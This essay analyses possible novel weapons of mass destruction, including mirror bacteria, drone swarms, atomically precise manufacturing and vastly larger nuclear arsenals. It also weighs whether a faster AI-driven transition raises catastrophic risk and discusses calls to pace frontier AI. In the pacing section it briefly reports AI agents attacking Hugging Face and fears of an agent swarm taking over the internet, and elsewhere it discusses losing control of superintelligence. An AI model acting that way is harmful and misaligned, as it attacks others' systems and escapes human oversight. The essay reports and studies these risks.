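Masks and far-ultraviolet lamps would help against germs that nobody has made yet, but no equipment works against every possible weapon. A technology explosion might produce weapons that defence planners have never considered. In 1948, a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction as the four traditional kinds and "any weapons developed in the future" with comparable destructive effects.

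A novel WMD is one that nobody has yet built, or has built only in numbers too small for mass destruction. It could come about in three ways:

- **New principles.** The weapon uses an effect that no earlier weapon used, as the atomic bomb used nuclear fission.
- **New production scale.** Factories make a known weapon in such numbers that its effect changes.
- **New combinations.** Someone joins existing technologies, as the superpowers did when they put nuclear warheads on long-range rockets.

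Weapons that rely on large-scale production need factories that rivals can see, and weapons that combine existing technologies use parts that specialists already know. A weapon based on a new principle can arrive with much less warning, because nobody knows what to look for before the discovery.

### What people expected of the atomic bomb

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected useful power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". By his own account, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon after reading a newspaper report of the speech, but he didn't know which element could sustain one. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split some of it, but believed they had made heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that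 the nucleus might have broken apart, but hardly anyone paid attention.

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of fission in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks. Experts then agreed that a bomb was conceivable but disagreed about whether it was practical. Niels Bohr thought a country would have to turn itself into one huge factory to build it. Einstein warned President Roosevelt in an August 1939 letter that the bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about a kilogram of nearly pure uranium-235 would be enough. Their figure was much too low, since the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, but it persuaded British officials to take the idea seriously.

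Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer, predicted that the atomic bomb would "never go off", even though he had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy. Even the people who built it were unsure what it would do. Before the first test in July 1945, their bets on its power ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT.

Governments also worried about weapons that were never built. In the mid-1930s the British Air Ministry offered £1,000 for a death ray that could kill a sheep at 100 yards. In 1935 Robert Watson-Watt and his assistant worked out that radio waves could not do this but could detect an approaching aircraft, which led to radar.

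In 1930 nobody had good grounds for expecting an atomic bomb, but by the spring of 1939 any competent nuclear physicist did. If that is typical, a weapon based on a new principle can be unforeseeable for decades and then become obvious to specialists within months. The first test came six and a half years after the discovery of fission, and much of that time was spent producing the uranium and plutonium. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, according to Nielsen. The bomb's history is therefore mildly reassuring about new weapons that need huge factories, but it is little evidence about those that can be made without them.

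### Four candidates

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss four possible weapons in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The table puts the same questions to each.

| | Physically possible? | Still to discover | Still to build | Who could make it | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror bacteria | Probably | How to make a mirror cell that lives and divides | Little beyond specialised laboratories | A few advanced laboratories, after years of work | Very hard once they spread |
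| Billions of tiny drones | Yes, but reaching every target is doubtful | Longer flight and cheap on-board targeting | Vast factories and a delivery network | A leading industrial state | Walls, nets, microwaves and other drones |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Disputed for the most powerful versions | Nearly everything | The first machines, and then perhaps very little | Nobody at present | Unknown |
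| A thousand times more nuclear warheads | Yes | Nothing | Reactors, warhead plants and missiles | Nuclear states with far larger economies | Deterrence, and some civil defence |

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems, and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria, recognise their targets largely by shape, so many might not recognise a mirror bacterium.

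In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other researchers from ten countries described the danger of mirror organisms in the journal *Science* and a 299-page technical report. Several of them had regarded creating such organisms as a long-term scientific goal until their own analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Their warning carries extra weight because scientists rarely argue against their own research plans.

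Laboratories have made mirror DNA, mirror proteins and enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. They have not made a mirror version of the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins, and nobody has assembled a living cell from non-living parts, even with ordinary molecules. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), participants in an American workshop in September 2025 said that making an artificial cell or a synthetic ribosome from ordinary molecules was itself a significant technical challenge. The summary of the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* says mirror organisms are widely expected to be at least a decade away. The J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics centre, also expects the work to need large investment and a decade or more (*Risks of mirror bacteria*).

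AI could shorten these estimates. Chan and colleagues report that current models predict the behaviour of mirror components poorly because they have little data to learn from. But much of the remaining work does not involve mirror molecules, and AI systems have far more data on ordinary biology. Think Global Health notes, for example, that research on ordinary synthetic cells could one day provide a blueprint for starting up a working cell. The experiments would still take time, so a tenfold speed-up in thinking would probably not shorten a decade of work to a year.

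Scientists also disagree about what mirror bacteria would do if somebody released them. The bacteria could eat only molecules that have no handedness, or the rarer ones that match their own. In May 2026, the first version of the preprint *Ecological constraints to mirror life* used mathematical models of competition for food to conclude that widespread establishment was "highly unlikely". By June, the preprint's abstract claimed only that mirror organisms might face severe limitations.

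Six critics, most of whom had co-written the original warning, replied in July. In *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"*, Agashe, Binder and colleagues (2026) point out that a population grows whenever its members reproduce faster than they die. Suppose, with invented numbers, that natural bacteria in a pond grow by 100 per cent a day and lose 100 per cent a day, 80 points to viruses and predators and 20 to other causes. Poorly fed mirror bacteria that grow by only 40 per cent a day, but escape the viruses and predators, would still increase by 20 per cent a day. If they suffered the same losses as natural bacteria, they would shrink by 60 per cent a day and disappear. Agashe and colleagues add that the preprint's own models allow an invasion once they include predators that attack only natural bacteria.

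Agashe and colleagues have the stronger argument here, because viruses and predators do kill a large share of bacteria in soil and seawater. The preprint also argues that the absence of natural mirror life suggests that it could not persist. Agashe and colleagues reply that evolution had no route from ordinary life to mirror life, which seems right. Both sides still rely on models, since nobody can test an organism that doesn't exist. A mirror germ could also kill the people it infected even if it didn't spread widely in the oceans.

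Medicine might offer some protection. One scientist complained that the 2024 warning included too little about how the immune system might respond and about the many drugs already available (American Association of Immunologists, 2025). Early experiments have not settled the question. Kleinman et al., in *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections*, concluded that the immune system recognises mirror protein fragments poorly, but a reviewer objected that the ordinary fragments in the same test had produced no measurable response either. British researchers have proposed detecting mirror organisms by the way light spirals from fluorescent dyes, but they have not yet run any tests (Nield, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*). Even effective drugs would not protect crops, forests or wild animals.

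### Where to stop mirror research

The synthetic biologist John Glass told the journal *Nature* that "pretty much everybody agrees" mirror life would be bad, as quoted by Smithsonian magazine. The dispute is about how early research should stop. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, scientists at a 2025 biotechnology conference declared that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an April 2026 MIT Technology Review article, quotes Ting Zhu, whose Chinese laboratory makes mirror molecules. He thinks that a mirror organism is far beyond present science and that a broad moratorium on early research is premature.

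Mirror molecules on their own cannot reproduce, and they could make durable medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. One workshop participant, Andrew Ellington, suggested that creating a mirror ribosome might be the line that nobody should cross. Others thought large hurdles would remain between a mirror ribosome and a self-replicating organism. That line would also rule out a possible way to make large mirror proteins cheaply. JCVI argues that existing chemical methods can supply any medical uses, in which case little would be lost. Gérard Escher, an adviser to a Geneva science foundation, prefers clear, narrow red lines to sweeping global rules, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). A narrow line is more likely to win the support of researchers like Zhu.

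A state would have little reason to use a weapon that could destroy its own harvests. The RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless gives three reasons why somebody might try to create mirror life: they might reject the warnings, believe they could contain the organism, or mistake it for a controllable weapon. According to the Think Global Health article, no scientist is known to still have the goal of creating it. That is encouraging, but nobody can check every laboratory.

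Kalra and colleagues argue that prevention has to succeed before the first mirror organism exists, because containment might fail with the first successful experiment. They expect few reliable warning signs. They want the United States to renounce mirror life publicly and work openly with China, because secrecy would breed suspicion. The history of the atomic bomb supports their concern about secrecy. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb after noticing that their journals had stopped publishing research on fission.

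### Swarms of very small drones

MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that one hangar could hold a lethal drone for everyone alive, and the arithmetic supports this. They assume 10 billion drones of 16 cubic centimetres each, which would fill 160,000 cubic metres, and a large hangar holds about 250,000. They infer that a state could perhaps build such a force quickly and secretly.

Getting the drones to their targets would be much harder than storing them. At 5 grams each, eight billion would weigh 40,000 tonnes, or about 400 loads for a large cargo aircraft. They would also have to be released close to their victims. The Black Hornet, a reconnaissance helicopter that British soldiers used in Afghanistan, weighed about 18 grams and flew for up to 25 minutes. At 5 metres a second it would cover 7.5 kilometres in still air, and a moderate headwind would stop it. Even with that range, an attacker would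 need more than 5,000 release points to cover the world's roughly one million square kilometres of built-up land. Smaller drones have less range. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a flying robot that weighs less than a gram as evidence that bumblebee-sized drones already exist, but it drew its power through a wire.

Each drone would then have to find a person, and most people spend most of their time indoors. A drone that small can hardly carry the sensors and computer it would need, and it could not open a door. AI research could improve the computer and the software much faster than the battery, which depends on chemistry. A surprise attack on one crowded city with a million somewhat larger drones is far easier to imagine and would still count as mass destruction, so the danger should not be judged by whether drones could kill everyone alive.

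The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of how such weapons perform. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, and Britain's defence ministry put Russian losses that year at roughly 400,000 killed and wounded. Even if drones had caused all of those casualties, that would be about 11 drones per casualty. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian attack drones failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming. Civilians attacked without warning would be easier targets than soldiers, and drones that steer themselves do not need a radio link that an enemy can jam.

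In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and released them beside air bases, so the drones did not need long range. They damaged or destroyed long-range bombers, some of which could carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine said the operation took more than 18 months to prepare. The same method could threaten part of a country's nuclear force without the exotic sensors that a disarming strike on submarines would need.

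MacAskill and Moorhouse write that drone swarms are currently much cheaper to build and operate than to defend against. That was true while Ukraine was firing missiles worth millions of dollars at drones worth tens of thousands. In 2025 Ukraine began shooting drones down with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. That year the American company Epirus also said its microwave weapon had brought down 49 drones with a single pulse, though a company's own demonstration is weak evidence, and microwaves that protect an air base would not protect a whole city. Still, these developments fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's suggestion that swarms might favour the attacker at first and the defender once both sides have spent more.

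### Atomically precise manufacturing

Atomically precise manufacturing means building objects by guiding reactive molecules to exact positions. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed it in the 1980s and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, its most ambitious form would be a machine like a 3D printer that could assemble almost any stable arrangement of atoms, including computer chips, medicines and mirror bacteria.

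The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that such machines could not work. He said a machine would need to control every atom around the point where a chemical bond forms, and its "fingers" would be too fat to fit because they would be made of atoms too. They would also be too sticky, because the atoms they held would bond to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that his machines would bring one reactive molecule to a chosen place, as ribosomes and enzymes already do.

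In their last exchange, in 2003, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but argued that enzymes need water and therefore cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would use mechanical positioning and work without water. In 2006 the US National Research Council reviewed the subject and found that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of products of such machines. It recommended experiments.

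MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some atomically precise manufacturing must be possible because living cells do it. This is correct, and Smalley had already conceded it, but cells build proteins in water, which doesn't show that dry machines could print weapons. AI has greatly improved the design of new proteins, and Drexler thinks it has unblocked progress, so manufacturing that resembles biology may arrive much sooner than the dry kind described in *Nanosystems*.

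The popular fear about atomically precise manufacturing is that tiny robots will copy themselves until they have consumed everything. Drexler later argued that useful manufacturing would not need machines that can survive and multiply in the wild, although somebody might still build them on purpose. A less exotic danger is that a small, general-purpose factory could make drones or missile parts in great numbers without the large plants that satellites can see. The technology would then matter more for shortening the warning time for other weapons than as a weapon itself.

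### Nuclear arsenals a thousand times larger

Enlarging a nuclear arsenal requires no new discoveries. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. To illustrate an industrial explosion, they imagine a thousand times as many warheads as today, or about 12 million.

Warheads are surprisingly cheap. Nielsen cites an estimate that an American B83 bomb, with a yield of up to 1.2 million tons of TNT, cost $4.9 million in 1996 dollars, including research and testing but not upkeep. In 2023 dollars, that is about $8,000 per thousand tons, or nearly $10 million per bomb. At that price, 12 million bombs would cost about $115 trillion, roughly what the world now produces in a year. An economy a thousand times larger could produce that much in nine hours.

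Producing the plutonium would take much longer. At about 4 kilograms each, 12 million warheads would need 48,000 tonnes, and the world has separated fewer than 600 tonnes. Today's power reactors would need more than a century to produce the rest, even if they did nothing else. A state would therefore have to build thousands of reactors, which its rivals could count. In an industrial explosion, however, states might build thousands of reactors for electricity anyway, and inspectors would have to track the fuel.

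It is harder to see why a state would want so many warheads. The world has around 12,000 warheads and somewhere around 10,000 towns and cities with more than 50,000 people, so there is already roughly one warhead for each. Extra warheads would mostly add fallout and soot, which would also kill people in countries that took no part in the war. The two superpowers cut their arsenals by more than four-fifths after 1986 while the world economy kept growing. The most likely reason for a state to reverse these cuts is a rival's missile shield. If the shield stopped 99 of every 100 missiles, the state would need 100 times as many to do the same damage.

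### Inventions that nobody has thought of

The table's questions cannot be answered for an unknown weapon. MacAskill and Moorhouse nonetheless include technologies "we haven't yet concretely anticipated" among the dangers, and their reasoning resembles Bostrom's urn, in which every discovery carries some small chance of disaster. The past century allows a rough estimate of the chance that research will produce a new weapon of mass destruction. Between 1925 and 2025 states developed two kinds of weapon that relied on new principles and could kill on a very large scale, nerve agents and nuclear weapons. If a century's worth of research produces two such weapons on average, the chance that the next century's worth produces at least one is 1 − e^(−2), or about 86 per cent. If the average is one in five centuries, the chance is 18 per cent. Two cases are far too few to choose between these figures,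 but they make it hard to defend a chance close to zero.

Very few inventions are weapons, but one would be enough to cause mass destruction. The proportion also depends on what people look for. Nielsen argues that dangerous weapons rarely turn up by chance and usually come from people who understand a subject well enough to search in the right place. Nerve agents are a partial exception. The German chemist Gerhard Schrader found the first one, tabun, in 1936 while trying to make an insecticide, and the German army then paid for the work that turned it into a weapon. Cheap AI research labour would make it easier for anyone with enough computing power to search for such weapons, or for antidotes.

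Sceptics also point out that weapons need factories, which take time to build and which others can notice. This argument is strong for nuclear arsenals and fairly strong for drones, although a drone factory can look like a toy factory. It fails for mirror bacteria, which a single laboratory might make. Some people can also notice a large project while others remain unaware of it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and Soviet spies had known about it for years when Harry Truman learned its full purpose, after he became president.

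States have also left weapons unused or given up ones they could have kept. Germany produced about 12,000 tonnes of tabun but never used it in battle, partly because its leaders wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve agents too. The United States tested bombs that scattered radioactive dust but abandoned them in the 1950s, and it ended its offensive biological programme in 1969. South Africa dismantled six nuclear bombs around 1990. By 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

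Serious exceptions include the Soviet Union, which expanded its biological weapons programme after promising to end it, and Syria, which used sarin in 2013. Most of the abandoned weapons also had limited military value or belonged to states that had better ones. This record therefore gives more reason to hope that states will refrain from building mirror bacteria, which would endanger their owner, than drones, which armies are buying by the million.

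In 1975 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against all new kinds of weapons of mass destruction. Western governments objected that nobody could define or inspect weapons that did not exist, and preferred to negotiate about each weapon once someone had identified it. That policy works only if there is enough time between identifying a weapon and building it. Mirror bacteria already meet the Western condition, because scientists have described them precisely, and nobody has made one yet. In 1995 governments set a precedent for acting early when they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army was known to have used them in war. They could define that weapon narrowly and militaries had little need for it, and both are also true of mirror bacteria.

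## Whether a faster transition is more dangerous, and by how much

Governments might manage to ban mirror bacteria if nothing else demanded their attention, but during a technology explosion they could also be dealing with drone swarms, automated hacking and doubts about their nuclear forces. According to this argument, the yearly risk of catastrophe rises for as long as the transition lasts. To test this, we need to ask how the dangers combine and how the length of the transition affects the total risk.

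### How dangers combine

One disaster can weaken the response to another. In 1918, influenza spread through army camps and troopships, and wartime censors kept newspapers from reporting how bad it was. The flu killed perhaps 50 million people, far more than the fighting did. Today, an epidemic might keep hospital technicians at home during a wave of cyberattacks, or a government might blame an outbreak on a rival it was already confronting. A shared danger can also bring rivals together, as when the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign to eradicate smallpox.

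Adding up the separate risks of several catastrophes overstates the chance that at least one will happen, because it double-counts the cases where more than one does. If nuclear war, an engineered epidemic and a crippling cyberattack each had an independent 10 per cent chance of happening in the next decade, the chance of at least one would be 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³), not 30 per cent.

Now suppose the disasters share a cause, such as hostility between the great powers. There is a 20 per cent chance of a hostile decade, in which each disaster has a 42 per cent chance of happening. There is an 80 per cent chance of a calm decade, in which each has a 2 per cent chance. Each disaster's overall probability is still 10 per cent. The chance of at least one falls to 21 per cent, but the chance of two or more rises from 2.8 to 7.7 per cent. Adding the probabilities therefore overstates the chance of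 at least one disaster, and assuming independence understates the chance of several. An intelligence explosion could be such a shared cause, since it would speed up many dangerous technologies at once.

Adding separate estimates can also count one event more than once. If hackers disabled a warning system and a nuclear war followed, one forecaster might classify it as a cyber risk, another as a nuclear risk and a third as an AI risk.

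### State risks and step risks

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2100 than by 2050. A step risk comes from a transition, such as crossing a minefield, and waiting longer before the transition does not by itself increase it. The danger of crossing the minefield depends on the route, though people usually choose worse routes when they run. Nuclear war between mutually vulnerable states is mostly a state risk, and losing control of the first superintelligence is a step risk.

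A faster transition reduces state risks, because the world spends less time exposed to them, but it may increase step risks by leaving less time to prepare. Bostrom judged the state risks before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, reports an objection based on the "Great Filter", the idea that something stops most life from spreading visibly through the galaxy. An AI takeover would not explain well why we see no such life, because the machines could spread too, so the objection suggests that other dangers may be larger than they look. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how often life begins.

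### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent until the world reaches a safer condition. Over 20 years the chance of war is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent. Over five years it is about 5 per cent. Reaching the safer condition in five years instead of 20 therefore lowers the total risk by about 13 percentage points.

The faster passage may add step risk, for example from a mishandled superintelligence. That risk matters only if no war has come first. If the slower passage had no step risk, the faster one would be more dangerous only if its step risk exceeded about 14 per cent (1 − 0.99^15). If the slower passage had a step risk of 5 per cent, that threshold would rise to about 18 per cent.

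All this assumes that the world is safe once the transition ends and that a faster transition doesn't carry a higher yearly risk. The table relaxes both assumptions for a five-year transition and compares it with a 20-year transition at a yearly risk of 1 per cent.

| Yearly risk during the five years | Yearly risk in the next 15 years | Chance of nuclear war over all 20 years | Extra step risk that would cancel the gain |
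|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 4.9% | 14.0% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 11.8% | 7.3% |
| 1% | 1% | 18.2% | No gain to cancel |
| 2% | 0 | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 4% | 0 | 18.5% | Already worse than the slow route |

Speeding up the transition does not reduce nuclear risk if nuclear rivalry is the same afterward as before. The same is true if the transition takes a quarter of the time but the yearly risk is four times higher, because the total risk over the transition does not change.

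### What experts and forecasters estimate

Surveys suggest that 1 per cent a year may be too high, at least for the worst wars. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey in which 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. In its 2022 tournament, the institute had asked about larger disasters over a longer period, defining a catastrophe as an event that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Rendall and colleagues cite for its forecasts of AI's arrival, included a narrower question about the effects of AI.

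| Question | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 1% | 5% |
| 2022: nuclear weapons kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 4% | 8% |
| 2022: AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% | 12% |
| 2022: any cause kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
| 2023: AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Not asked | 5% |

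If the risk is spread evenly over 21 years, the specialists' 2024 answers imply about 0.24 per cent a year, and the superforecasters' about 0.05 per cent. Shortening the transition from 20 years to five would then justify at most 3.6 percentage points of extra step risk on the specialists' figure, or 0.7 on the superforecasters'. These figures make the case for hurrying through the nuclear danger much weaker than it was in the example, unless smaller nuclear wars also count heavily.

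The experts' answers in the 2022 tournament also show why separate estimates should not be added. Their medians for AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens (3 per cent for pathogens) sum to 23 per cent, which is more than their median for all causes combined. Part of the excess arises because different specialists judged different dangers and because medians need not add up.

It is hard to say how far to trust such figures. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the yearly risk had been 1 per cent throughout, the chance of going that long without nuclear use would have been about 44 per cent, and even at 3 per cent it would have been about 8 per cent. This record therefore rules out very high rates, but it is too short to show whether the superforecasters' figure is more accurate than one twenty times larger. The superforecasters' answers are also hard to reconcile,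 because they imply about the same yearly rate for a war that kills 10 million people as for one that kills 800 million. Part of the reason may be that the answers came from different groups and covered different periods.

Specialists may have overestimated catastrophic risks before. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar's office asked 85 security experts for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Their average answer was 29 per cent. No attack came, though a single decade without one cannot show that they were wrong. Superforecasters, by contrast, have underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament their median date for an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Months of debate in the tournament, with prizes for persuasion and accuracy, did little to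 narrow the two groups' disagreement about AI.

None of these surveys asked how nuclear risk would change if AI compressed decades of research into a few years. The epidemic survey asked about particular AI abilities, but not about a general acceleration. There is therefore no published median estimate of how much a faster transition would change the risk. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* claims that the yearly risk would rise significantly, but it doesn't give a number either.

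### Whether speed itself raises the risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) accept that technology may have brought humanity into a "time of perils" but dispute that this is a reason to slow down. If the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, the total risk is roughly the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the years spent there, summed over all levels. Doubling the speed of progress then halves the time spent at every level and so halves the total risk, even though the dangerous levels arrive sooner.

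In their model, richer societies also give up more consumption for safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Faster growth might therefore lead people to pay for protection sooner. They acknowledge that acceleration could still be harmful if it adds enough risk directly or if policy fails badly enough.

According to the argument about world order, acceleration adds risk directly. In the bargaining example, a declining state could accept a 30-point fall in its chance of winning a war if the fall took six years, but not if it took one. Missile crews also need time to build decoys, and hospitals need time to replace old computers. If the yearly risk rises exactly in proportion to speed, the shorter duration cancels the increase and pace doesn't affect the total risk. If it rises more steeply, a slower transition is safer. The risk of preventive war seems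 to rise more steeply, because below a certain speed such a war does not happen at all. The risk of an accidental nuclear launch in quiet times looks much more like Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case.

### The case for moving quickly

Sarah Kreps makes the main strategic argument for speed in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the greatest danger is the "pre-AGI zone", a long period in which governments know that powerful AI is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. A government that cannot tell whether a rival's project is defensive or offensive assumes the worst. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

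She also expects AGI to help. It could simulate a blockade or sanctions and warn leaders how the other side would probably interpret them, reducing the misreadings that turn crises into wars. Rival governments would keep their own systems but share some testing methods and output formats. If their forecasts roughly agreed, diplomats would have a common starting point.

The proposal depends on openness as much as speed. Kreps assumes that governments can see one another's test results, computing power and other signs of progress, and she admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that opens up while its rival hides may lose. The Cold War also suggests that openness contributed more to stability than speed did. American and Soviet weapons advanced very quickly before 1962, and relations became steadier once satellites let each side count the other's missiles and both had forces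 that could survive an attack. A fast race in secret would have none of these benefits. The models in Payne's simulated crises also predicted their opponents least accurately near a deadline, when Kreps's proposal would most need accurate predictions.

In the next chapter of the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed makes people careless. Companies used to hold some finished models for many months before release, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did. Brundage also expected AI to make biological attacks dramatically easier by the end of 2025, but the laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit for novices. His evidence about shrinking test periods doesn't depend on that forecast and bears most directly on step risk.

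AI might also remove some reasons for war. Rendall and colleagues, who argue against a race, list several possibilities, including economic growth that eases tensions and makes scarcity a less common cause of conflict. This would probably help with disputes over oil or farmland. It would help less with Taiwan, because Beijing claims sovereignty over that particular territory. If abundance arrives only after the transition, it will also come too late to help during the dangerous years. And people who expect one country to control most of the new wealth have more to fight over.

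More credible promises would ease the commitment problem that causes preventive wars. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes possible "treaty bots", AI systems that both parties can inspect and that enforce an agreement between them, or automated armies that verifiably cannot break one. The same technology would let a state commit irrevocably to retaliating against an attack. This could deter attackers, but the state could not stop its retaliation after a false alarm. Rivals would first need a way to verify these systems, as with Delaney's proposed rule for AI systems.

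Faster research would also bring forward vaccines, detectors and secure software, though people would still need time to put them to use.

A different argument for haste is that people are already dying. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If a patient has 40 years left and a successful operation would give her 1,000, she gains on average unless her chance of dying in surgery exceeds 96 per cent. Bostrom concludes that even high odds of catastrophe are often worth accepting, and that the best plan in many of his models is to move fast and then pause briefly. The calculation counts only the interests of people already alive, and Bostrom acknowledges that he set aside how to minimise the risk to humanity as a whole. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls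 the accelerationist position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Even on Bostrom's terms, a short delay does less harm than the surgery comparison suggests. Roughly 60 million people die each year, about 0.75 per cent of those alive. A two-year delay would therefore be worthwhile for existing people if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1.5 percentage points, which is a modest reduction if the chance is already high.

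### The calls to pace development

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and ask the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They wanted the means to slow down later, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement doesn't call for a pause. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the obstacle is that no company can slow down alone without losing too much ground to its competitors.

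Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models. The head of Anthropic gave two reasons. AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

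1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators access like that of employees, so that they can check safety practices during training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

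Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He thinks today's models can, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is an argument about step risk, and the example above gives a rough estimate of the risk that the delay would add. At the nuclear specialists' rate, two more years of exposure add about half a percentage point of nuclear risk, and even at 1 per cent a year they add two points. Slowing for that long is worth the added risk if Amodei is even roughly right about what researchers would learn.

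Amodei's position is closer to Bostrom's than the titles of their writings suggest, since both want most of the waiting to happen when models are advanced enough to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without people), and pace the most advanced development.

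### What critics say about pacing

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race produces bad outcomes but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when a company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares proposes it. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports a worry that new rules would protect large firms from smaller rivals. In the same article, the AI researcher David Krueger says regulation isn't enough and calls for an indefinite international moratorium. President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax", and Mark Zuckerberg argued that companies already have strong reasons to make their systems safe.

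Others doubted that anyone was slowing down. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted in September that no company supporting the plan had named a future model it would delay because of it. OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run, but that was a response to its own security incidents.

The most serious objections concern China and verification. Amodei wants to slow development while using export controls and protection against theft to stop China from catching up. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that these aims conflict, citing a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply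 doesn't make it more afraid. The newspaper therefore favors putting more effort into sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing.

The two parts of Amodei's plan also affect the risk of war differently. If both countries slowed down, power would shift more gradually and a preventive war would be less tempting. Widening the American lead would make such a war more tempting, because China would expect to lose more relative power. Chinese leaders have shown little enthusiasm for the campaign so far, and China called it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

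Amodei offers the Cold War limits on strategic arms as a model for his speed limit. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside a data centre. The test ban of 1963 left out underground explosions because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance. Governments could likewise begin by limiting what they can observe, such as the number of chips in large data centres, and limit the rate of self-improvement once embedded evaluators can measure it. A limit on chips would be crude, and better algorithms would gradually weaken it, but it would not have to last long to provide the year or two that Amodei wants.
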